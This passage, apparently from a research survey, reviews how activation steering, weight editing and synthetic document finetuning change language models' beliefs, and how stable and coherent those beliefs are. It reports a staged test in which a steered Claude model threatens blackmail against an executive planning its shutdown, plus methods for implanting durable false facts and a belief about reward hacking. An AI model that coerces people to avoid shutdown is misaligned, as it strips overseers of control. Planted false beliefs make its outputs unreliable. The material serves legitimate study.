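Bigelow and Wurgaft's team proposed a formula that covers steering and prompting together. They asked models questions such as whether a given statement is something they would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona, for example a narcissist. If N is the number of these examples, the formula for the model's belief that it should answer as this persona is

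log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The term b is the model's starting view, or prior. The second term is the evidence from the examples, where α makes each further example count for less. The last term is the effect of steering, where the coefficient a converts the steering strength m into log odds. Steering at a given strength adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, the probability follows an S-curve as m increases, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

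Suppose that steering adds 4 to the log odds. Its effect on three invented prompts would be:

| Evidence in the prompt | Log odds before | Probability before | Log odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | −6 | 0.2% | −2 | 11.9% |
| Somewhat against | −2 | 11.9% | 2 | 88.1% |
| In favour | 2 | 88.1% | 6 | 99.8% |

The same amount of steering has little effect in the last case but reverses the model's answer in the middle one. Steering can therefore look harmless on one set of prompts and drastically change behaviour on another. The formula also implies that a steered model needs fewer examples to adopt the persona.

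For five personas in Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Its predictions of how many examples would switch the model's behavior correlated with the actual numbers at 0.97. But the pattern held only for moderate steering strengths, with m up to 3 in either direction for some personas and 1.5 for others. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The formula fits averages over many questions better than single answers.

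Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change of belief because it enters the formula where a prior would. This is partly reassuring because strong enough evidence in the prompt can still outweigh the steering, as in the first row of the table. But people usually want a correction to apply only where it is relevant, and a constant shift applies to every input. For example, adding a general truth direction to every statement would make a model more likely to accept all of them, including the false ones.

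In this formula, examples never reduce the weight of the model's starting view, but Kawada and Kellis found that a single message makes models give that view less weight. The tasks are quite different, so both results may hold. The persona questions have only two answers and no consequences to work out, so a good fit doesn't show that the model reasons from a steered belief.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

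To test whether steering changes what a model reasons from, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task in which a changed premise has exactly one correct consequence. The model reads a list of moves and writes down its state after each one. There are eight possible states, each combining one of four regions with one of two phases. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of the phase. Shih and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to do this under two sets of rules.

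They then edited the activation at the token for the current phase, changing the internal value to the opposite phase but leaving the written text as it was. If the model computes from the internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited phase. The model did so 80% of the time under the first set of rules and 91% under the second, compared with about 2% when they made the same kind of edit to unrelated parts of the activation.

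An edit that simply pushed the model towards one answer could also produce those numbers, so Shih and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the edit but changed the next move. The model's next phase changed to match, and the model favoured the result of the actual move over that of the alternative by 57 percentage points under one set of rules and 68 under the other. In the second test, they copied in the activation from another run that had passed through the desired state but then entered a different phase. If the copied activation carried an answer, the model should have repeated that phase. Under the first set of rules, the model followed its own next move in 80% of cases and the other run's continuation in 20%. The gap was wider under the second set.

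Mistral-7B gave similar results, with agreement of 93% and 94%. When Qwen wrote its own list of states under the second set of rules, it followed the edited version about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. The effect persisted less strongly under the first set. Still, the model itself worked out consequences several steps away from the edit.

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors, an established kind of steering vector that makes a model perform a task such as translation. They made each vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention components over prompts with ten correct examples. To test it, they shuffled the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, added the vector, and checked whether the model performed the task anyway.

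On the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases under the first set of rules, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The two edits produced similar answers but were very different, since at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that the direct edit changed.

They also compared a function vector with a model's natural activation when it reads correct examples. Qwen had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate from English to Spanish. The percentages show how much each intervention favoured the right answer, relative to copying in the natural activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

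| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its effective strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At the strength where it worked, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. The natural activation and a vector of natural size both had little effect at that layer. Both should have worked if the larger vector worked by restoring the model's ordinary state for the task.

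The vector's direction mattered in Llama, where four other directions of the same size did little or made things worse. In Qwen, three directions taken from other tasks or prompts did slightly better than the intended one, at 61 to 67%, while a random direction reached only 17.5%. Much of the effect in Qwen thus came from making a large change of roughly the right kind. In further tests, subtracting the vector a few layers later removed its effect, so the model had not turned the change into a state that persisted without the vector. When Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models adapted, but steering still shifted answers somewhat towards the old label.

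These results are too narrow to show that steering in general only pushes a model toward certain answers without changing what it reasons from. Shih and colleagues used one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. They also intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so they would have missed a natural state spread over several tokens or layers. The successful edits were in models trained to write down each state at a known place, and ordinary beliefs are probably harder to find.

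Their test is still useful for judging other work. To show that an edit has changed a state, a researcher should keep the edit fixed, change the task that depends on it, and check that the answer changes accordingly. The swap from France to China passes a version of this test, because the same edit produced a different and correct answer to each question. The reversed verdicts on Spanish words and the steered personas haven't been tested this way.

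### Effects on neighbouring concepts

Steering one belief often moves others. In *Stories in Space*, a model read simple synthetic stories and rated six emotions after each sentence. Steering it towards sadness raised its ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness. The effects were larger between emotions that the model treated as similar, with a correlation of 0.65 between similarity and effect. Some of this is a legitimate ripple effect, since a sadder story probably should seem less happy, but it is less clear that it should seem angrier. Steering doesn't separate justified changes from unjustified ones, because its effects spread by similarity rather than logical implication, much as weight edits spread to facts that share the edited weights.

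The similarity pattern at least makes some side effects predictable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that side effects are systematic but highly asymmetric, so steering one behaviour may affect a second even if steering the second does not affect the first. The size of the change depends mostly on the behaviour being affected, while its direction depends on both the steered and the affected behaviour.

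The effects of steering also depend on how the vector is made. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared several methods for reducing one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One method also reduced a second kind, while another, based on subtracting averages, made the second kind worse. Steering only under certain conditions often reduced the side effects while keeping most of the intended effect, which fits the view that constant steering changes too much else.

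Steering may be a particularly poor way to change factual beliefs. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits and misaligned dispositions, but did much worse at making the model imitate a public figure. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question (44.0 versus about 80 for prompting) and less coherent (49.3 versus about 88). Imitating a public figure isn't the same as believing a new fact, but both require specific information, and adding one general direction to the activations supplies little of it.

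### A belief about being tested

Steering has had an effect in a case involving a model's beliefs about its own situation. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario as an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and the executive's plan to shut it down. Without steering, the model never blackmailed the executive, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and related words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Sutradhar and Roger had seen no clear change in a similar scenario when they stated in the prompt that the situation was real, but they used a different model, so the results don't directly compare steering with prompting. Removing several concepts together may also have changed more than the model's belief that it was in a test.

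## The view that models have no settled beliefs for a correction to spread through

Anyone who says that steering removed Claude's belief that it was in a test assumes that Claude had such a belief. Claims about editing, retraining and arguing with a model involve a similar assumption, because a correction can spread through a model's beliefs only if they already fit together. Sceptics doubt that they do. Some add that even a perfect reasoner often couldn't work out what follows from an edit. If so, a low score on ripple effects may reflect a badly posed question.

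### What a rational reasoner would change

Philosophers have two main standards for changing beliefs. One is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that this theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, together with everything those sentences imply. To revise K with a new claim p, one removes just enough to stop K from implying that p is false, then adds p and its consequences:

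K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here \* stands for revision, ÷ for removal and ¬p for the denial of p. The revised beliefs have to be consistent, and they should keep as many of the old beliefs as possible, a requirement called minimal change. Researchers who edit models have much the same requirements, which they call ripple effects and locality.

Suppose someone believes that the Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris, and then learns that the tower is in Rome. Giving up either belief restores consistency. Logic alone doesn't determine which to give up, so the AGM theory needs a ranking of which beliefs are most worth keeping. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first. This rule would keep a law of nature despite a single odd observation, but it doesn't obviously help someone choose between the two beliefs about the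 Champ de Mars.

The other standard is Bayesian. Beliefs come in degrees, called credences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core rules for them. Credences must obey the laws of probability. When new evidence arrives, a person drops every possibility it rules out to zero and scales up the others by a common factor. With some invented starting credences, the Rome case looks like this:

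| Possibility | Before | After learning that the tower is in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | 99.9% | 0% |
| Workmen moved it from Paris to Rome | 0.06% | 60% |
| Eiffel built it in Rome, and the Champ de Mars is in Paris | 0.03% | 30% |
| Eiffel built it in Rome, and the Champ de Mars is there too | 0.01% | 10% |

This reasoner is now 90% sure that the park is in Paris, assuming it is also in the second row. But someone with different starting credences could follow both rules and end up at 20%. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Because of it, nobody can judge an edited model's answer about the park irrational without knowing the model's credences before the edit.

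In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a related point about editing benchmarks. They call the old beliefs held fixed when working out an edit's consequences the "deduction anchor". For example, if the edit is "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo" and nothing is held fixed, it doesn't even follow that the tower is in Japan. Holding fixed every belief that doesn't directly contradict the edit keeps both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France", which puts Tokyo in both countries. Liu and colleagues argue that Cohen and colleagues' ripple-effect tests implicitly use this second rule.

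They also tested whether such conflicts make models less certain, by telling models that one city was near another city in a different country and then asking which country the first city was in. The models became less confident in their top answer, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. A drop in confidence after an edit may therefore be a sensible response to an unclear instruction.

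### Twelve problems with editing a belief

In their 2024 critique of model editing, Hase and colleagues set out twelve problems in three groups. The first group is about what a good edit would be, and includes the problems of missing context and many possible worlds, which make the Rome edit unclear. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs. Someone who has seen only black ravens might learn that a previously unseen object is a green apple. If they thought it was the only object left unseen, they can now be certain that all ravens are black. If they thought billions of objects were unseen, they learn almost nothing about ravens.

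Another problem in this group is how readily a model should accept an edit. Developers want to be able to change any belief, however basic, but nobody can list everything that would follow from some changes. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it's unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Developers also want the model to reject falsehoods from untrustworthy users, and standard editing tests don't separate the two cases. The AGM theory doesn't solve this problem. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, critics object that the theory assumes new claims are always accepted and puts too few constraints on repeated revisions. The last problem in the group is the amount of computation required, since an agent that worked out every consequence of every new fact would never get anything else done.

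The second group concerns tests. Many consequences of a belief are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change how likely one thinks it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. Some test claims, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too vague to have a right answer. Tests that correct a model's real errors need questions that the model gets wrong, and these become harder to write as models improve.

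The third group concerns whether models have beliefs that anyone could edit. A model learns from text by millions of authors who disagree with each other. Hase and colleagues discuss Jacob Andreas's proposal that such a model simulates speakers, and that only the simulated speakers have beliefs. An edit might then change what one speaker says but not what the others say, which would explain why some edits work in one context and fail in another. A second possibility is that a model is more like a database. Nobody expects a database to repair its own contradictions, so keeping the model consistent would be the developer's job.

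Hase and colleagues don't endorse either picture. They point out that later training on human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers, which may give a chatbot a view of its own. But even a model with beliefs might lack a way of revising them that an edit could trigger. Training teaches it to predict fixed text, so a few more gradient steps on "Beyoncé's last album is" needn't cause anything like rational revision. Another problem is that a model can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

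### A test with exact answers

To avoid disputes about what should follow from a correction, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate it. They took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata and linked their properties so that, for example, where a person studied makes some occupations more likely. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them from scratch. The model memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

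They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It estimates a person's occupation by averaging over the places where the person may have studied:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person)

The sum runs over all schools. An edit such as "Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University" enters the Bayesian model as up to 1,000 new observations, which changes the probabilities for her school and therefore for her occupation. The team made 5,000 test edits to the language model with a rank-1 LoRA correction, and compared its answers with the Bayesian ones:

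| Answers matching the Bayesian model | All edits: before | All edits: after | Edits that should change the linked fact: before | Edits that should change the linked fact: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| The linked fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same property of another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

Changing Grace Stone Coates's school should also have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the inference. Across the edits in the last column, it got the linked fact right 1% of the time. The edited model also didn't reliably accept the sentence "Grace Stone Coates educated at San Salvador University is true", although it completed the first part correctly.

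This result is clearer than those from the earlier benchmarks because the right answer is not in dispute. But it is weaker evidence about models in general, because the model is tiny and its probabilities for a claim and its negation did not sum to one even before any edit. A model that had memorised each person's job without learning that schools predict jobs would also fail this test, whatever the editing method. Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better.

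### How firmly models hold what they already believe

If a model had settled beliefs, some of them should be very hard to dislodge. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims that they thought should be central to any picture of the world: that the Earth is round, that the moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They acknowledge that the last is the least central. They tried to talk eight models available in October 2025 out of these claims, then repeated the experiment in February 2026 with eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

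The conversations contained no evidence against the claims. They relied on appeals to friendship and trust, general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and pressure to be consistent with earlier concessions. Each model had five fresh conversations per claim. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in at least one of the five.

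They found a way to make every model give up its claim. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns, often under social pressure alone. Some of the February models resisted social pressure and pointed out the manipulation, but gave in to longer arguments about the limits of their knowledge. No model kept its claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, which is what many people do when a philosopher asks them to prove that they aren't dreaming.

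The at-least-one-run rule makes this finding much weaker than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues don't report how often models gave way, or how many only suspended judgement. They didn't test people or less central claims for comparison, so they can't show that models protect central beliefs less than people do, or that models protect them no more than trivial ones. A model may also have been going along with the user. They left out openly hypothetical answers to try to exclude such cases, but a model can play along without saying so. They do show that these models' commitment to very well-supported claims was not unconditional.

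Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a score. A model may give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equal support, yet also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. Their measure, graded belief stability, is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

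Here P is something the model believes, and x ranges over all the other statements in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve. Pr(P | x) is the support for P given x, and t is the lowest support among the model's beliefs. If support for P stays above t given 176 of 200 such statements, P's stability is 0.88. Dies and colleagues estimated these figures from activations, using probes that sort statements into true, false and neither. To get Pr(P | x), they ran the model on the sentence "Given x, P".

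Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. How strongly a model supported a claim on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. The team then paired beliefs that had similar support but different stability, and had a user challenge each belief three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but most of the differences were small and uncertain. Only 11 were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below.

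The coherence results offer some support to both sceptics and their opponents. At most 0.21% of statement pairs had probabilities that fitted together exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make probabilities fit was only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. The stability scores depend a good deal on the choice of probe and on how one estimates Pr(P | x), so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

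### The same evidence, arranged differently

A reasoner with settled credences should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this with real biological data. A model reads a hypothesis and results from related experiments, then gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis might be, for example, that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell.

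In the order test, one strong supporting result appeared first, fourth, seventh or last among ten results, and the other nine were neutral. In the combination test, the model saw a supporting result alone, a mirror-image result that pointed the other way alone, and both together. The effect of the pair should roughly equal the sum of their separate effects. Igoe and colleagues measure effects in decibans (dB), where 10 dB multiplies the odds by ten.

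| Model | Gap between the pair and the sum | The gap as a factor in the odds | Extra effect of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, answering at once | 7.54 dB | 5.7 | +0.69 dB |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 2.87 dB | 1.9 | +0.20 dB |
| Ibis0 classifier | 4.16 dB | 2.6 | +1.01 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 dB | 1.4 | −0.27 dB |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.26 dB | 1.1 | −0.03 dB |

The Ibis0 classifier is a version of Qwen3-30B that the team trained to give accurate probabilities. It made the best forecasts of any model in the study but was also the most affected by order. Good forecasts therefore don't guarantee consistent beliefs. All the models also overreacted to evidence. When Qwen3 answered immediately, its log-odds changed about eight times as much as the outcomes justified.

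The combination test is slightly unfair, because a rational reader who sees two contradictory results might trust both less, in which case their effects shouldn't simply add up. Even so, the results differ widely between models. GPT-5.6-sol was nearly consistent on both tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models inherently lack stable credences.

The way a researcher asks also affects how consistent a model's answers are. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When Li and colleagues read them from Qwen3.8-27B's first output token, the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. When the same model wrote its probabilities out, the sum was off by 0.122. For Jev, a commercial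 model designed to output probabilities, it was off by 0.064.

Errors like these can cost money. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet will win, so someone who buys both loses $5 whatever happens. The Qwen results also confirm Hase and colleagues' worry about two channels, because a researcher measuring how much an edit changed the model's credence would get different answers from the token probabilities and the written probabilities. Models don't all show these problems to the same degree. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-5 met the negation rule almost perfectly.

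### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that belief can be a matter of degree. A model need not be perfectly consistent for the word "belief" to be useful, and Dies and colleagues' small adjustments suggest that many models are consistent enough. This seems right, but their experiment measured resistance to challenge. It did not test whether correcting a stable belief spreads further than correcting a fragile one.

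Another reply is that people are incoherent too. Psychologists have found that when people judge three or more alternatives that cover every possibility, the probabilities they give tend to add up to more than 100%. The AGM theory doesn't describe actual people either. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted its belief set as everything a person is committed to believing, which is far more than anyone has worked out. So a missed consequence doesn't prove that a person or a model lacks the original belief. But this doesn't help a developer who needs the consequence to change.

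A more practical solution to the problem of many possible worlds is to describe the world in more detail. If the developer adds that engineers took the Eiffel Tower apart in 2031 and rebuilt it in Rome, the Champ de Mars and the 1889 World's Fair stay in Paris. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an event of this kind for each edit in an existing benchmark, along with five questions, one of which the description left open, so the right answer was "I don't know". LLaMA2-7B-Chat was generally more certain of its answers when given the event than when given only the bare fact. This suggests that some of the earlier uncertainty came from the edit request, though greater certainty doesn't mean the answers were more often right. The universe contexts in synthetic document finetuning serve the same purpose as these events.

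Many consequences of an edit don't depend on which possible world is chosen. Every row of the Rome table that is consistent with the edit puts the tower in Italy, except any in which Rome is not in Italy. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* includes a rating guide, which gives as an example of a clear mistake a passage saying that the artist Giovanni Battista Piranesi, who died in 1778, oversaw the tower's construction in Rome in 1887. No choice of possible world makes that passage acceptable. Underdetermination therefore can't explain most of the failures on multi-hop questions, where the edits and the question usually determine the answer.

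Measurement is harder to fix. The write-up of the honey experiment, in which a model told to pretend passed every belief test, concludes that the metrics are the core problem in changing models' beliefs. On this view, a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies, some of which can be present without the others, rather than a clear belief that a researcher could check. This matters a great deal when someone keeps adjusting a method until the scores go up, because the method may be getting better only at producing the tested tendencies. It is less of a concern for a model nobody has tampered with, since it has no particular reason to pretend. One suggested remedy is to test whether the model still acts on a claim when doing so conflicts with another goal, such as protecting a user from harm. This test can also mislead, because models sometimes give harmful answers in role-play too.

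The evidence weighs against the broadest sceptical claim, that there is nothing in a model to correct. The more consistent models are too close to coherent for that, and Anthropic's swap from France to China changed several related answers at once. The narrower objections still hold. A bare edit leaves many of its consequences open, and whether a belief counts as changed depends on which of the model's tendencies the researcher measures. When a correction fails to spread, it is also often unclear whether the method was at fault or the model's beliefs never fitted together. Testing the unedited model on the same kind of inference, as Zhong and colleagues did with GPT-J, helps to separate these explanations.

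## Prompting, weight editing and document training tested on the same facts

In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues compared an unedited model with three versions given the same false facts through a system prompt, weight editing or synthetic document finetuning (SDF). This is the most direct comparison of these methods. Facts in the system prompt spread to related questions but gave way under challenge, and facts added by weight editing barely spread. Facts from SDF spread and held up, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. The pattern is somewhat less clear-cut in detail, because some of the tests favored prompting and the set-up put weight editing at a disadvantage.

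### The facts and the methods

In the main experiments, the researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the facts into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
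| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | News in the training data |
| After the training cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read |

For prompting, they chose the best of 20 system prompts using a test in which the model reads the true and false accounts side by side and decides between them. This was also the hardest test in Wang and colleagues' earlier study. For SDF, they used their standard 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. For weight editing, they used *AlphaEdit*, which restricts each change to protect existing knowledge.

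*AlphaEdit* requires short statements with a subject and a new ending, but each false fact was a story several paragraphs long, so the researchers turned every clause into a separate edit. An edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it to the other edits. A longer sentence can identify it, but *AlphaEdit* locates a subject by the activation at the end of its name, which also reflects the words before it. The new information then becomes tied to that wording. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not help, and the researchers never fully solved the problem. Editing therefore did poorly partly because it was not designed for this task, although edits had also spread poorly on benchmarks made of single facts.

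The study did not include activation steering, so it can't rank all four methods. It also covered only factual claims, and Slocum and colleagues note that many safety applications would involve values or large systems of connected beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* later adapted several of their tests to a belief about reward hacking, and added a measure of how favourably the model rates the reward-hacking examples it is about to be trained on.

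### Using the fact in other work

Three tests measured whether a model used the implanted fact when nobody asked about it directly. For the cake claim, they worked like this:

- **Downstream tasks:** The model does a practical job, such as writing code for a smart oven or making a web page with a recipe.
- **Causal implications:** The model answers a question about something the claim would affect, such as safety rules about temperature in a commercial bakery.
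- **Fermi estimates:** The model makes a rough calculation, such as a bakery's yearly budget for maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each response by whether it better fitted a description of the true situation or a description of the false one.

The prompted and SDF models generally responded as if the false fact were true, even in contexts several steps removed from it, though they did so less for egregious facts in the practical tasks. The edited models mostly failed all three tests, often picking up one aspect of a story without the rest. Slocum and colleagues also translated direct questions about the facts into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The SDF models gave the false answer as often as they did in English, although they had trained only on English documents. Weight edits in a bilingual model, by contrast,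 had mostly failed to carry over to its other language.

These scores can miss differences in how much a false fact affects a model's estimates, as one of the subtle facts shows. The claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios, as an invented Dr Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. The researchers asked each model to estimate the yearly tuition revenue from graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million and explained the growth of such programmes by the invented research. The prompted model also mentioned the theory but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million estimated by the edited model, which didn't mention it.

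The theory seems to have had little effect on the calculation in the prompted answer, but a judge looking for signs of the false fact could still count that answer as a success. One question is weak evidence, and nobody knows what the revenue would be if the theory were true. Still, the example suggests that some responses scored as reasoning from a fact only mention it.

The scoring rules make the three tests hard to compare. Slocum and colleagues discarded any response the judge found ambiguous. They told the judge to call generic responses ambiguous in the practical tasks, so that score covers only responses that clearly favoured one version. On causal implications, a response with no trace of the false fact normally counted as agreeing with the true one.

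The scores for events after the cutoff are little help in judging any method, because the unmodified model also tended to favor the false version. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false versions, in which these events didn't happen, seemed more likely. On direct questions, the unmodified model declined to answer 50% of the time and the SDF model 20%, and the scores exclude these refusals. The published list of false facts also includes an event that did happen, the attacks on Minnesota legislators in June 2025.

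Sutradhar and Roger reused the three tests on Qwen3-8B with their stricter rule, which fails any response that cites the prompt. The ordinary prompted model scored close to zero on every test because, although it often used the fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Models trained on documents about a single fact didn't have this problem. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Sutradhar and Roger prompted with a plain statement of the fact, which is probably less persuasive than the original study's best of 20 prompts. Still, prompting's good scores in the original study are better evidence that models use what they are told than that they believe it.

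### Defending the fact

Besides warning a model that it had just been trained on something false and having a second model debate it, Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the false fact. Here is how two of the models responded about the Kansas vote, in which the real voters rejected the amendment:

| Challenge | Prompted model | SDF model |
|---|---|---|
| Told that its training included something false | The amendment failed | The amendment passed, 52% to 48% |
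| Asked to find the error in a passage saying it passed | It failed, with 59% against | It passed, though the passage may be unclear about the abortion ban that followed |
| Four turns of objections | Its own account is "problematic" | It passed, and the narrow margin is consistent with that |

When it was told about the false training, the edited model also answered that the amendment had failed, so the edits had evidently not changed its answer.

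The other facts followed a similar pattern. The warning about false training greatly reduced belief in prompted facts but only slightly reduced belief in facts from SDF. When asked to find the error, SDF models usually missed it, except in the least plausible claims. In debates they kept most of their facts and often tried to persuade the other model, citing details from the invented story.

These challenges are harder on a prompted model in one respect, because the conversation contains both the false fact and the challenge. The model may just be following one of two conflicting instructions. An SDF model gets only the challenge from the conversation. This difference might explain why prompted models abandon the false fact when challenged, but it doesn't make prompting any better for a correction that users are likely to dispute.

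Resisting objections in a debate is also not always a sign of strong belief, because the objections can be bad. In the Kansas debate, the second model's objection was that a four-point margin was too small for the amendment to have taken effect at once. An amendment that wins narrowly still passes, so a model that firmly believed it had passed should not have changed its answer. The prompted model reasoned poorly when it backed down, even though doing so brought it closer to the truth.

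For some stronger objections, Slocum and colleagues looked for real facts that contradicted each implanted claim and presented them to the SDF models. The models kept the false claim, often accepting both it and the contradicting fact with vague remarks about needing a "nuanced understanding". Slocum and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also means the new belief had not spread to everything it conflicts with. A consistent reasoner would have revised one of the two beliefs or found a specific way to reconcile them.

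SDF models changed their beliefs much more readily when given a detailed account from an apparently authoritative source. When a simulated web search returned the full true story, belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. When the unmodified model received a search result with the false story, its beliefs shifted about as far toward that story for most kinds of fact, so the implanted facts were roughly as vulnerable to a search result as the model's original knowledge. This fits Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give too little weight to their own view when a tool contradicts it. An agent could therefore abandon a correction after reading a single web page that contradicts it.

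### Pretending, and thinking for longer

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending, as the honey experiment showed. Slocum and colleagues therefore told an unmodified model to pretend that each false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly once told to examine its own reasoning. They also tested both models in situations where acting on the false fact would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model used the false fact much less often than the SDF model. This is reasonably good evidence that SDF does more than teach the model to play a role, at least for plausible claims.

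To test whether more thought would undo a false belief, they trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the facts. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to imagine having anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use fixed numbers of reasoning tokens. None of these consistently reduced belief. On the cake question, the model recalled that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. A model switched between the false claim and the truth during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on egregious facts and away from it on plausible ones.

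The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself. Current models reason for much longer and may be better at catching such errors. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. If so, longer reasoning alone might not help.

In two further experiments, the researchers found no sign that more capable or better informed models resist SDF. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, where they had to train on invented conversations instead of documents, belief was strongest in the largest model. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF before implanting the facts, and it believed them as strongly as it did without that training. But GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, and a model trained on a description of SDF may still not detect when SDF is used on it.

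### Two kinds of truth probe

A truth probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation at the end of a statement, and w and b are numbers the probe has learned. If the score is above zero, the probe labels the statement true.

An *ordinary truth probe* learns w and b from general knowledge unrelated to the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues used 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. They applied the probe to questions like "What is the equation for gravitational attraction?", once with the true answer and once with the false one. They counted a fact as implanted only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false. Most prompted and SDF facts met this condition, apart from the most egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues take such errors as evidence that the model really believes the false fact.

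That interpretation is hard to accept for prompted facts, since prompted models abandoned them so easily. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts. An ordinary probe seems to pick up what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which may differ from what it would say in another one. The probe's results also depend on format. When statements were written as chat replies, it classified many of the false ones as true, even in the unmodified model.

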